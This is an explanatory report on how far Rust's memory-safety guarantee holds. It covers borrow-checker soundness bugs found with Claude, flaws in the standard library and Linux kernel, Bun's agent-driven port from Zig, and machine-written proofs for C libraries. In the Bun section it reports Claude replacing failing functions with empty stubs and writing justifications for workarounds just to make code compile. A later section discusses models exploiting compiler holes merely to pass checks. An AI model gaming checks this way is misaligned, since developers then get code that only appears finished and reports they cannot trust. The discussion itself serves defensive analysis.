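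The Rust Project gave the issue high priority but not its highest. It reasoned that a bug nobody found in 11 years can't be easy to hit, and that exploiting it takes a deliberately malicious destructor. In mid-October it had no target release for a fix.

### A move hidden inside an index

Issue 160525, filed on 4 August, was still open on 3 December, with a contributor working on a fix. A five-line program written entirely in safe Rust triggers the bug, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026).

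It relies on the fact that an index in Rust can be a block of code. In `grid[0][{ ...; 0 }]`, the program runs whatever is inside the braces and uses the final 0 as the index. Suppose `grid` is a two-dimensional array whose elements are numbers stored on the heap:

1. The program starts to create an exclusive reference to an element of `grid[0]`.
2. To get the second index, it runs the block. The block moves the inner array out of `grid` and drops it, which frees the number.
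3. The program finishes creating the reference, which now points to freed memory.

The borrow checker should detect that the move conflicts with the borrow, but it does not. Miri reports a use-after-free when it runs the program.

The compiler had a similar error before. *Built-in indexing doesn't ensure bounds checks stay valid*, an issue by matthewjasper, demonstrates it with the expression `x[1][{ x = y; 2 }]`. Here `x` starts with two elements, so the bounds check on `x[1]` passes. The block then replaces `x` with an array of one element, but the program still reads `x[1]`, which is now out of bounds. The project has closed that issue, but the error with moves remained undetected.

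Volunteers traced issue 160525 to a test build of 23 April 2019, in which the project switched on its current borrow checker. That checker, which replaced a very limited one, therefore accepted at least one unsafe program that nobody noticed for seven years. This is a reason for caution about Polonius, which is to replace it.

About 178 soundness issues were open in early December. They vary a lot in seriousness, and programmers have known about some for years. In 2024 a group published a library, cve-rs, that deliberately produces use-after-frees and buffer overflows from safe code.

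### Looking for holes by trying to prove there are none

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find issue 160525 as part of the company's study *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published on 2 December 2026. A logic bug makes software break its own rules without crashing, so sanitizers don't detect it. A compiler that accepts an unsafe program has such a bug. `rustc` is written mostly in Rust, but memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in the compiler's rules.

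The researchers tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the two simplest worked best. In one, an agent reads the source code and looks for faults. In the other, the model tries to write an informal proof that the program is correct, and wherever the proof fails, it looks for an input that breaks the program.

The researchers tested both methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Faisal reports that reviewing the code found 11 and informal proofs found eight. When they told the model which properties the code was supposed to have, informal proofs found all 21, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out what to prove.

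Rust's compiler is a good target for this method because its most important property is already known. Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, meaning that a program never treats memory as the wrong type. The attempt turned up several dozen issues. Some already had fixes, and others were still being reported. Carlini, who says he is not a Rust expert, had experienced Rust developers check the counterexample behind issue 160525 before he filed it. Other candidates still need checking, so the final number may change.

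Anthropic calls these findings bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. A hole in the compiler can do harm only once someone compiles a program that triggers it.

The same method found more than 100 soundness bugs in another checker, the eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic, and the verifier must reject any that could misuse kernel memory. Its bugs are more dangerous than the Rust compiler's because an attacker may write the program it checks, while Rust code usually comes from someone who wants it to work. Linux developers have patched one of the verifier bugs, CVE-2026-98041.

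### Misplaced trust in the standard library

The guarantee also depends on the authors of Rust's libraries. In November 2026 Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, described several errors that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had found there with an AI-powered scanner. In some cases a program written entirely in safe Rust could cause undefined behaviour. The errors fall into three patterns:

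- **Trusting code not to panic.** Unsafe code often leaves data in an invalid state for a moment. If it calls somebody else's function at that moment and the function panics, Rust may release the invalid data.
- **Trusting user-supplied implementations.** An iterator, which produces items one at a time, can report how many items remain. If a library reserves that much space and writes without checking, an iterator that produces more items causes a write past the end.
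- **Trusting the underlying system.** A library might give the operating system a buffer and then believe whatever length the system reports back. A wrong length could lead to a read past the end of the buffer.

The panic problem is easy to reproduce. This function is not from the standard library, but it has the same kind of fault. It is meant to replace a value with the result of applying a function to it:

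```rust
pub fn replace_with<T>(slot: &mut T, f: impl FnOnce(T) -> T) {
    unsafe {
        let old = std::ptr::read(slot);   // copy the value's bytes out
        let new = f(old);                 // f now owns that copy
        std::ptr::write(slot, new);       // put the result in slot
    }
}
```

The compiler would not normally let a program move a value out of a reference, because that would leave nothing behind. `std::ptr::read` gets around this by copying the bytes and leaving the originals in place. The value then has two owners until the last line overwrites the original. A safe caller can break the function:

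```rust
let mut name = String::from("Ada");
replace_with(&mut name, |s| {
    if s.len() < 5 { panic!("name too short"); }
    s
});
```

1. `read` copies the three numbers that make up the string, so `name` and `old` hold the address of the same text.
2. The caller's function takes ownership of the copy, finds that the name has only three letters, and panics.
3. Rust releases everything the function owned, which frees the text.
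4. The panic continues into the caller, and Rust releases `name`, which frees the same text again.

The call works for any name of five letters or more. One such call runs every line of `replace_with`, so tests can reach full line coverage without revealing the double free. Ending the process if `f` panics fixes the function by preventing the second release.

These findings show that the standard library still contained vulnerabilities, although the contest to verify it had found no previously unknown ones. All three patterns depend on something outside the function with the unsafe code, such as a caller's panic or the operating system's reply, and a proof about that function can easily assume that it will not cause a problem.

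Bae concludes that the first two patterns remain hard to avoid even though programmers know them well, and that tools can now find errors at the boundary with the operating system. Bae still thinks Rust's standard is worth keeping.

### Unsafe code in libraries and in the Linux kernel

Ordinary libraries receive less scrutiny than the standard library. In 2021 researchers built a static analyser for a few known faults in unsafe code, including the panic problem, and ran it on all 43,000 packages in Rust's public registry. The scan took six and a half hours and found 264 new memory-safety bugs. Those bugs led to 112 advisories, just over half of the memory-safety advisories in Rust's security database since 2016. Experts had often written the faulty code, and two of the bugs were in the standard library.

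The Miri survey's figure of 7.8% is much higher, but Miri also checks the aliasing rules. Neither figure measures the chance that a program using these libraries has an exploitable error.

The Linux kernel received its first CVE for Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, in December 2025. The flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that Android programs use to communicate with each other. Binder keeps a doubly linked list of requests to be notified when a process dies. Removing an item changes its neighbours' links, and the code uses `unsafe` to do that. According to a comment beside the unsafe code, this was safe because an item was always either in its owner's list or in no list.

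Another function broke that assumption:

1. It took the lock that protected the list.
2. It moved all the items to a temporary list.
3. It released the lock and went through the temporary list.

While it did so, a second thread could take the lock and remove an item as if it were still in the original list. Both threads could then change the same links at once, corrupting them and crashing the kernel. The developers fixed the flaw by making the function take items directly from the original list.

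Safe code in one function had broken a condition that unsafe code in another function relied on, as in the earlier `set_len` example. The compiler's thread checks did not help because the `unsafe` block made the compiler accept the removal. In C, the code would have had no `unsafe` marker and probably no comment stating the assumption, so a reviewer would have had less help finding the mistake.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who announced the CVE, pointed out that the kernel's C code had received 159 CVEs the same day. This comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because Rust made up a tiny part of the kernel. The kernel's developers also assign CVEs freely, and many of the 159 were not memory errors.

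### Whether programmers hit compiler holes by accident

Nearly all memory errors in Rust come from unsafe code. Of the 186 older bug reports mentioned in the previous section, only one did not involve unsafe code, and that one was a compiler bug. Kobzol notes that undefined behaviour in Rust needs `unsafe` in the vast majority of cases.

The program in issue 160525 looks odd. Programmers seldom put a block of code inside an index, and they have no obvious reason to destroy the array there while borrowing from it. Macro-generated code might do this by accident, but that would be very rare.

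Issue 164250 is less reassuring. In the Russian Linux forum thread *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет*, shdown (2026) observes that such holes are not unusual but that this one stands out because the code is so simple. In shdown's version, the destructor passes the stored value to a function that the user supplied. Rust programmers routinely do this to run clean-up code at the end of a block. The harm occurs when the supplied function saves the reference in a variable that outlives the data.

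So the destructor need not look malicious, despite the project's note. This could still happen by accident only if three things coincided: a type with a lifetime condition, a short-lived reference that arrives in one of the few ways the compiler fails to check, and a destructor that lets the reference escape. A programmer who made the mistake would normally expect the compiler to catch it.

The hole's age, which the project cites, is good evidence that ordinary code rarely triggers it by accident. If ordinary code often did, someone would probably have traced a crash to it in 11 years. Age is poor evidence about what a deliberate search would find, as the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg showed.

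Android's record gives a rough upper limit on how often compiler holes cause accidental flaws. Google found no such flaw in 5 million lines of Rust, so by the rule of three the rate is probably below 0.6 per million lines. If people have found only 37% of the flaws so far, the limit rises to about 1.6. Both figures are far below even the low estimate for C, 110 per million lines.

Holes in the compiler's checks matter more when people rely on the compiler for security. Some services compile and run Rust code from strangers, and some reviewers accept a contribution more readily if it contains no `unsafe`. A hostile contributor could use a hole to hide a memory error in such code. But a hostile library that runs with a program's full permissions can often steal files without corrupting any memory, so the absence of `unsafe` is not enough reason to trust it.

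### A model that only has to satisfy the compiler

Training can reward a model for code that compiles, and an agent may keep editing a program until the errors stop. Either could in principle lead a model to a hole in the compiler. Matsakis's argument that types keep agents on track assumes that agents stray by mistake and do not look for gaps.

Anthropic's study removes any doubt that models can find these holes when someone asks them to. Nobody appears to have published a case of a model using one merely to get its code past the compiler. It usually has much easier options:

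- It can call `clone` or use `Rc`, which costs some speed but is safe.
- It can write an `unsafe` block, which removes the check openly.
- It can leave out the feature that caused the error, since code that does nothing also compiles.

Issue 164250 could be an exception. The compiler rejects a program that puts a short-lived reference into a `Keeper` while creating it. An agent might well respond by creating the `Keeper` empty and filling it on the next line, which makes the error disappear. It could do this without knowing about the hole, and the result is usually harmless because few destructors let a reference escape. But an agent that makes thousands of such attempts is more likely than a person to accidentally make an edit that compiles only because of the hole.

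Operating systems provide another way around the compiler's checks. On Linux, a program can read and write its own memory through the file `/proc/self/mem`. Opening and writing a file doesn't require `unsafe`, so safe Rust can corrupt any part of the program this way. Rust's documentation treats this file as outside the guarantee. A model is unlikely to use it by accident, but a check that only searches the code for `unsafe` would miss it.

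Developers can reduce these risks with little effort. The setting `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject every `unsafe` block in a package, though not in the libraries it uses. If a test runs the faulty code, Miri detects the error in issue 160525, and AddressSanitizer detects the one in issue 164250. Rewarding a model only when its code compiles and passes both tools' checks would remove most of the benefit of exploiting a hole.

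### One faulty checker or many faulty programs

The 178 open soundness issues show that Rust's guarantee is only as good as `rustc`, a large, imperfect program. But removing faults from `rustc` takes different work from removing memory errors from C programs.

If 1,000 C programs each contain a use-after-free, somebody has to find and fix each one separately. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November. If 1,000 Rust programs contain memory errors because of the same hole in the compiler, the Rust Project fixes the hole once. The corrected compiler then rejects all 1,000 at their next build and points to the faulty line in each. The project can estimate in advance how many programs a fix will affect by compiling the public packages with the corrected version, as it often does before a risky change.

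The shared checker has drawbacks too. An attacker who learns of a hole can look for it in every Rust program. Programs keep the error until someone rebuilds them. The same is true of flaws in the standard library, because Rust normally copies the library into each program. A C program usually loads its standard library from the operating system when it starts, so one system update can repair every program on the machine. A fix may also break correct code that depended on the old behaviour, so the project has a reason to move slowly.

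C compilers have bugs too, so C programs carry that risk on top of their own memory errors. Models should also shrink the list of Rust's holes faster than people could, if the project has enough volunteers to check the reports and write the fixes. Once the project fixes a hole and adds the program that triggered it to the compiler's tests, later versions are unlikely to reopen it, however much new code people and models write.

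## Rust written by language models

The compiler applies the same rules to all safe Rust, so a model's safe code gets the same memory-safety guarantee as a person's. Models can also write `unsafe` code, where the guarantee depends on the model being right. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how much unsafe code models write and how often they get it wrong. One very large rewrite in May 2026 provided evidence on both.

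### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it mainly in Zig, which, like C, has manual memory management. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explained the decision to leave Zig in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner has an interest in the result because he used a model from his employer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The Bun team already ran its test suite under AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock, much as defenders of C recommend. The last Zig release still included fixes for a double free and several use-after-free errors and out-of-bounds accesses. In one case, a user's JavaScript could make an internal table grow while Bun held pointers into it, which is the growable-array bug again. Bun's plan for the rewrite, quoted in the forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, estimated that a borrow checker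 and automatic clean-up would have turned 75 of the bugs it counted into compile errors.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) objects that the team could have restructured the Zig code instead of rewriting it in Rust, and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper. Sumner had considered stricter ownership conventions in Zig, but thought they would be clumsier than Rust and guarantee nothing.

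Sumner did not simply ask a model for a Rust version:

1. He spent about three hours with the model writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones.
2. Agents went through the fields of every data structure and recorded how long the data behind each had to live.
3. Agents translated 1,448 files, keeping the original structure. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections.
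4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The job took 11 days, cost about $165,000 at list prices, and added just over a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

Many reports said that 99.8% of the tests passed. Vanek's *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline* says the port had reached that figure after six days, but all the tests passed on all six platforms by the time Sumner merged the code on 14 May. Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests. The suite made about 1.4 million separate checks on Linux.

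### A safe function that could return freed memory

The next day a user reported that the code failed basic Miri checks and allowed undefined behaviour in safe Rust. wiggels-dev (2026) gives a simplified version of the faulty code, which stores a file path:

```rust
pub struct PathString { slice: &'static [u8] }

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(s: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { slice: unsafe { std::mem::transmute(s) } }
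    }
    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] { self.slice }
}
```

`transmute` tells the compiler to treat a value as a different type. Here it turns a reference that may be short-lived into a `'static` one, which promises that the data will last for the whole run. A safe caller can break that promise:

```rust
let text = Box::new(*b"Hello World");
let path = PathString::init(&*text);
drop(text);
println!("{:?}", path.slice());    // reads freed memory
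```

The compiler accepts this because the signature of `init` wrongly treats the path as independent of `text`. The likely cause is the literal translation from Zig. A Zig pointer carries no lifetime, so the original structure could not record how long the text must last, and the translation used a made-up lifetime that would compile.

An ordinary Rust design would keep the connection:

```rust
pub struct PathString<'a> { slice: &'a [u8] }

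impl<'a> PathString<'a> {
    pub fn init(s: &'a [u8]) -> PathString<'a> { PathString { slice: s } }
}
```

With this version, the compiler rejects `drop(text)` because `path` still borrows from `text`. But a structure that contains a `PathString` would usually need a lifetime label too, and so would any structure containing that one. About 70 places in Bun called `init`. The team chose a smaller fix, marking `init` as `unsafe` and documenting that the text must outlive the path.

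That fix made the function's condition explicit, but the compiler still did not check it. Each caller must now guarantee that its text lives long enough, as a C programmer would. Calls to `init` now require an `unsafe` block, so the team has a list of places to inspect, but it gave up the automatic check at all of them, including any that a later change might break.

wiggels-dev argues that Rust's tools caught an error that Zig would have let through. That is partly right. Miri checks only the code it runs, so somebody first had to write the short program that misused `init`. That program also does not show that any of Bun's own calls were wrong. But because a safe Rust function counts as faulty if any safe caller can misuse it, a stranger could find the fault by looking at one small type.

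### Thirteen thousand unsafe blocks

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which a model generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe`. It estimated that developers could convert about 9,300 to safe code and that about 4,000 would have to stay. Its plan starts with repairing safe functions that were wrong in the way `init` had been. Until the team does that, code that calls those functions does not have Rust's guarantee, even if it contains no `unsafe` itself.

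By July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%. The share in Android's Rust is similar, at 4%, but Android's developers wrote much of that code for new components, while Bun's Rust came from a line-by-line port from Zig. Bun's total had hardly changed in seven weeks. Sumner expects it to fall as the team replaces the translated code with ordinary Rust, though never to the level of a pure Rust project, because Bun depends on large C and C++ libraries.

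Most of the unsafe blocks are a single line, often one call into such a library. A single line can still be hard to get right. In one case, Bun called a C library, libuv, to close a pipe. libuv finishes closing the pipe later and keeps a pointer to it until then. The Rust code held the pipe in a `Box`, so Rust freed it automatically at the end of the block. libuv would have had a dangling pointer, and its final callback would have freed the same memory again.

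The error compiled because the borrow checker does not track pointers that C code keeps. Rust's automatic clean-up, which prevents many other mistakes, helped cause this one. A second copy of Claude found the error before the merge. This copy saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and had been told to assume the code was wrong.

Miri now runs on a growing part of Bun in the project's automated tests. It can't follow most calls into C, so the team needs other checks for the code that makes those calls, which is also where the compiler helps least.

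### Compiler errors as a list of work

The rewrite shows why compiler errors suit agents. Each error includes a file and line number, so a program can divide 16,000 errors among 64 agents. An agent can also check its fix by recompiling, without needing an input that triggers the fault.

Agents can also make code compile without implementing it. Early in this stage, Claude took the instruction to make everything compile as permission to replace the failing functions with empty stubs. It also wrote long comments justifying workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

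Rust use is growing quickly as agents take over more of the writing. David Tolnay, whom Matsakis quotes, reported that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far this year as in the previous nine years combined. This growth doesn't show that agents do better in Rust than in C. Bun doesn't show this either, because it is one project with no control group, and the new version also benefited from extra review, new leak detection and more fuzzing. A fair experiment would give the same agent the same tasks and budget in both languages, then count working programs, memory errors and uses of `unsafe`.

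### Is code that compiles roughly correct?

Greg Brockman has remarked that Rust code is roughly correct if it compiles. The Rust version of Bun offers a test of this, since the agents writing it had a working original to copy. When every part first compiled, the program did not link, and once it linked, it panicked immediately on starting. After agents had repaired basic commands and worked through the tests on one machine, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed in the first full automatic run.

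Passing every test did not finish the job either. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so its argument, which inserts the file, is evaluated in every build. Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds, along with the insertion inside it. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during development worked in debug builds but broke in release builds. The types were correct, and Rust's borrowing rules don't forbid leaving a file out.

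The bounds checks that the Rust compiler adds did limit the damage from another regression. A leftover placeholder made the blocks of a table far too small, so real projects could trigger a hidden off-by-one error. The Zig release for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks, so the same access would have written past the end of an array. The Rust version panicked instead, and affected users had a crash but no memory corruption.

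Brockman's remark is more accurate for memory errors in safe code than for correctness in general. Even for memory errors, it is true only if the unsafe code that the safe code relies on is correct, and the compiler does not ensure this. `PathString` compiled even though its unsafe code was wrong.

The Rust version seems better than the Zig version it replaced. By Sumner's count, it fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. When both built the same project 2,000 times in one process, memory use reached 6,745 MB in the Zig version and 609 MB in the Rust version. The Rust version is also 2% to 5% faster on most of Sumner's benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. Meanwhile, continuous fuzzing of the parsers had made 100 billion runs and led to about 15 fixes.

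### Google's GIF library

Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils used Gemini to translate giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF images, into Rust. This smaller rewrite allowed a closer comparison of the old and new code. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) gives the fullest account.

Gemini translated the C, keeping the function names so that existing C programs could call the Rust version without changes. People then corrected its handling of ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust exchanges pointers with C. Finally, the team used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results, and Gemini fixed the differences this exposed. The team required both versions to produce identical pixels when decoding more than 30 million real GIFs. It also fuzzed the system for six days and 200 million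 runs.

Model-written tests often repeat the model's own misreading of a task. This method avoids that problem because the old library supplied the right answer. Bun had a similar advantage because its test suite predated the Rust code. A model writing a new program has neither an old library nor an existing test suite to check against, so these two successes are better evidence about translation than about new code.

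Differential testing can reveal mistakes in the original, though not ones that both versions share. The fuzzing found a mishandled case in the C version's decompression and an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write as NVD's *CVE-2026-26740*. By then Google was running the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect its servers.

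The Rust version ran about as fast as the C. Google also removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of its systems, which shortened the slowest requests. Without them, security depends heavily on whatever unsafe code remains. The Rust version must contain some, because functions that C programs call with raw pointers need it. 何 doesn't say how much, but Google has published the code as giflib-rs, so outsiders can count it. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that such translations still need human oversight.

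A proof could cover the inputs that fuzzing never tries. Runtime Verification rewrote a small C parser in Rust, compared the two versions by fuzzing, and then translated the Rust into the proof language Lean to prove properties for every input.

### What happens to flaws that are already there

Both projects translated code that mostly worked. Wu, Yang and Hua, in *Security Risks of Transpiling C Programs to Rust*, started from 25,183 small C programs, each with a deliberate flaw. They translated each one with C2Rust, a tool that follows fixed rules, and with GPT-4, a model that is now very old. Then they compiled and ran the results:

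| Outcome | C2Rust | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler rejected the program | 9,319 | 11,915 |
| The program crashed or panicked | 4,882 | 3,803 |
| The program ran with no sign of the flaw | 10,982 | 9,465 |
| Share of flaws caught | 56.4% | 62.4% |

GPT-4 did better mainly because it often replaced raw pointers with vectors and boxes, which the compiler can check. C2Rust instead reproduces C's pointer operations in unsafe code.

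The programs in the third row did not all contain a hidden danger. The researchers examined samples by hand and found three explanations:

- **The translation removed the flaw.** One C program reserved 10 bytes for ten integers, which need 40. The Rust version used a vector, which reserved the right amount.
- **The translation changed what the flaw does.** Adding 1 to the largest integer is undefined behaviour in C. The Rust version used an addition that wraps around to a negative number, which is well defined but may still be the wrong answer. A different memory layout can likewise keep a buffer overflow from showing.
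- **The flaw survived in unsafe code.** One program copied a large buffer into 50 bytes through raw pointers, in Rust exactly as in C.

Memory errors that Rust missed can therefore remain in programs whose unsafe code kept the flaw and in programs where the flaw no longer shows. The researchers do not say how many there are, but AddressSanitizer's results give a minimum. GPT-4 translated 3,385 programs with a memory error into Rust that ran without reporting an error, and AddressSanitizer flagged 1,270 of these translations (38%). For C2Rust, it flagged 2,283 of 4,260 (54%).

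The catch rates may also be too high because any rejection by the type checker counted as a catch, even if it had nothing to do with the flaw. The compiler rejected all 1,994 of C2Rust's translations of programs with faulty input checks. Rust does not look for missing input checks, so most of those translations probably failed for unrelated reasons. An agent would fix the compiler error and carry on, perhaps leaving the flaw in place. The study also used debug builds, in which integer overflow causes a panic, whereas release builds wrap around by default.

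Two real vulnerabilities show that translating C to Rust can give uneven results. In the Unix tool `sudo`, a trailing backslash could move a pointer past the end of a buffer, and both C2Rust and GPT-4 kept that error in unsafe code. In a Linux graphics driver, the C code stored a 64-bit size in a 32-bit variable. C2Rust copied the conversion, while GPT-4 happened to choose a 64-bit type, which removed the flaw.

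A current model would probably do much better than GPT-4 overall. But the mistakes in Bun and giflib were in similar places, where Rust passes pointers to C or where the translation kept the original code's memory handling.

### What a reviewer still has to read

A reviewer looking for memory errors in Rust can start from the unsafe code. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, reading Bun's 27,000 unsafe lines would take 90 hours, compared with 2,600 hours for the whole program. The actual time would be between the two, because unsafe code can depend on the safe code around it, as in the `set_len` example. For example, checking the one-line `transmute` in `PathString` requires knowing how long every caller's text stays valid.

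In an AI-assisted audit that Openwall (2026) published in August, the auditors confirmed 63 faults in Rust software by running an input that triggered each one. They discarded or downgraded candidates they could not reproduce. Some faults began when safe code truncated a number that then reached an unsafe operation. A reviewer who read only the code marked unsafe could miss these. Developers can make review easier by turning on a rule in Clippy, Rust's standard code checker, that requires a comment beside each unsafe block explaining why it is safe. This gives the reviewer a claim to check, though a language model can write a convincing comment for a false claim.

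Reviewers need to read the logic in all code, and in security work most of the remaining faults may be logic errors. Ubuntu 26.10 uses Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp`, `mv` and `rm`. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), Ubuntu's Rust tools have had 44 security advisories, none of them for a memory error.

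## Machine-checked proofs for existing C programs

A C programmer can get a guarantee over all executions without changing language, by proving that a particular program never misuses memory. Keller's plan was a version of this, in which the proof came first and a translator then produced the C. Proving properties of existing C code used to take specialists years. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools it needed. If a language model can write the proof as well as the code, the argument for using C no longer has to depend on tests.

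### Preconditions and loop invariants

This function sets every element of an array to zero:

```c
void clear(int *a, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        a[i] = 0;
}
```

A proof starts with a precondition, a statement that must be true whenever the function is called. Here it is that `a` points to a block of at least `n` integers that the function may use. The loop is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible `n`. It therefore needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. For this loop, `i <= n` is enough:

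1. At the start `i` is 0, so `i <= n` holds.
2. Another round begins only if `i < n`, so `a[i]` lies inside the block and the write is allowed.
3. Adding 1 then makes `i` at most `n`, so the invariant still holds for the next round.

These steps cover every length at once. If the loop condition were `i <= n`, then `i` could equal `n` in step 2, and `a[n]` is just past the end of the block. The proof would fail at the faulty write, without anyone having to find an input that triggers it. A proof can also fail on correct code because the chosen invariant is too weak, and someone then has to find a stronger one.

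### Owning memory in separation logic

The proof above assumed that the block was still allocated. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, keeps track of whether it is. Its basic statement is a claim to own memory. `a ↦ job` means that `a` is the address of a live `job` and that only this piece of code may use it. A star joins two claims about separate memory, so `a ↦ job * b ↦ job` means there are two jobs with no bytes in common.

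The earlier function `finish` frees one job and then writes to another. C does not stop a caller from passing the same job twice. In separation logic, its proof runs as follows:

```
at the start:         a ↦ job  *  b ↦ job
after free(a):                    b ↦ job
after b->done = 1:                b ↦ job
```

Calling `free` uses up the claim on `a`, so no later line may access that job or free it again. The claim on `b` covers separate memory and remains, so the write is allowed. A caller that passed the same job `x` twice would have to prove `x ↦ job * x ↦ job`, which is impossible because one job cannot lie in two separate parts of memory.

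The frame rule makes this practical for large programs. A function's proof covers only the memory the function uses, and whatever the caller has proved about other memory still holds after the call. Each function can therefore be proved separately, much as Rust's signatures let the borrow checker check each function separately. A Rust signature that takes a `Box<Job>` and a `&mut Job` carries the same information as the first line of the proof, and RustBelt uses a separation logic to define what such types mean.

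Separation logic can also describe programs that the borrow checker rejects. In a doubly linked list, a proof can use one claim for each node and treat the `prev` and `next` pointers as ordinary values stored there, so no node needs to own another. However, somebody must write the preconditions and invariants. A C programmer can put them in special comments, and a tool called CN checks the code against them. CNnotator uses a language model to write those comments.

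### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker needs no invariants. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, turns the result into a logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether any input makes an access go out of bounds. If one does, the solver returns it. With a limit of ten iterations, the checker covers `clear` for every array of up to ten elements, whatever its contents.

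A checker misses bugs that appear only after more loop rounds than its limit allows. The growable array from earlier has room for eight numbers and moves only when a ninth is added, so a checker that follows the filling loop for five rounds doesn't detect the dangling pointer. Some checkers can also test whether any run needs more rounds than the limit. If none does, the result is a full proof for that function, which is realistic for a loop over a 16-byte key but not for one over a large file.

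The checker also needs a harness that calls the function and models its environment. AutoSOUP uses language models to generate these harnesses. If a harness assumes too much, for instance that a length never exceeds ten, the checker can miss an error.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest proof effort for existing C so far appeared in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes joint work with Theorem, a company that specialises in proofs about software. The researchers did not have to invent a specification for each library, because they started from fuzz tests that already existed in OSS-Fuzz. Each run of a fuzz test covers a single input, and the researchers turned the test into a statement about all inputs:

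1. They compiled the fuzz test and its library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. They stated a theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq.
4. Rocq's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid, checked it.
5. Where a bug made the theorem false, Claude patched the code and proved the theorem for the new version.

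Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. A bounded model checker would not be able to handle inputs of this size, because a loop that reads such a file byte by byte can run 67 million times. A proof that uses a loop invariant avoids this problem because the invariant does not depend on the number of iterations.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). For cJSON, a small library that reads the data format JSON, Anthropic reports about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code, against about 23 for seL4. No person could review such a proof, but nobody has to, because the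 kernel rejects any step that does not follow. Language models suit the task because a model that makes things up wastes time but cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker.

### Bugs that turned up on the way

A program with a reachable memory error cannot be proved memory-safe, so attempting the proof exposes the error. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser written in C. Another, in a decompressor, needed an input of about 20 MB. This is twenty times the largest input AFL tries by default, so an ordinary fuzzing campaign would not have reached the bug.

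Anthropic also compared the two methods on seven planted bugs. Random testing missed five of them, and the proofs missed none. This was expected of the proofs, since a sound checker cannot accept a proof of a false theorem. The comparison was still a useful check on the parts of the work outside the proof, because a badly stated theorem or a faulty description of the processor could have let a planted bug through. Seven bugs are too few to estimate how often random testing misses one.

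### The conditions on the October proofs

These theorems are narrower than a proof that the whole library is memory-safe. The 239 entry points average about two per library. The theorems do not cover an application's calls to other functions in the same library, or calls to the same functions in an order that the fuzz test never uses.

The theorems also apply to a program with one thread and a fixed memory limit, running on a formal model of Linux rather than the real system. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and hardware errors among the remaining risks. Most programs use dynamic linking, which means they load their libraries from the operating system when they start.

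A proof about the compiled RISC-V program does not depend on the C compiler being correct, but it covers only that compiled program. If the C source contains undefined behaviour, a compiler for another processor may translate it differently, as GCC and Clang did with `reset` at different optimisation levels. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and no one has verified the machine code they run.

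*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close that gap. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. glibc has several versions of common functions and picks the fastest for the processor. In one version of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, 316 instructions do what 14 do in the simpler library that Anthropic's programs used. The theorem still assumes one particular processor, one thread and an operating system that grants every memory request. It also allows the program to crash while glibc starts up.

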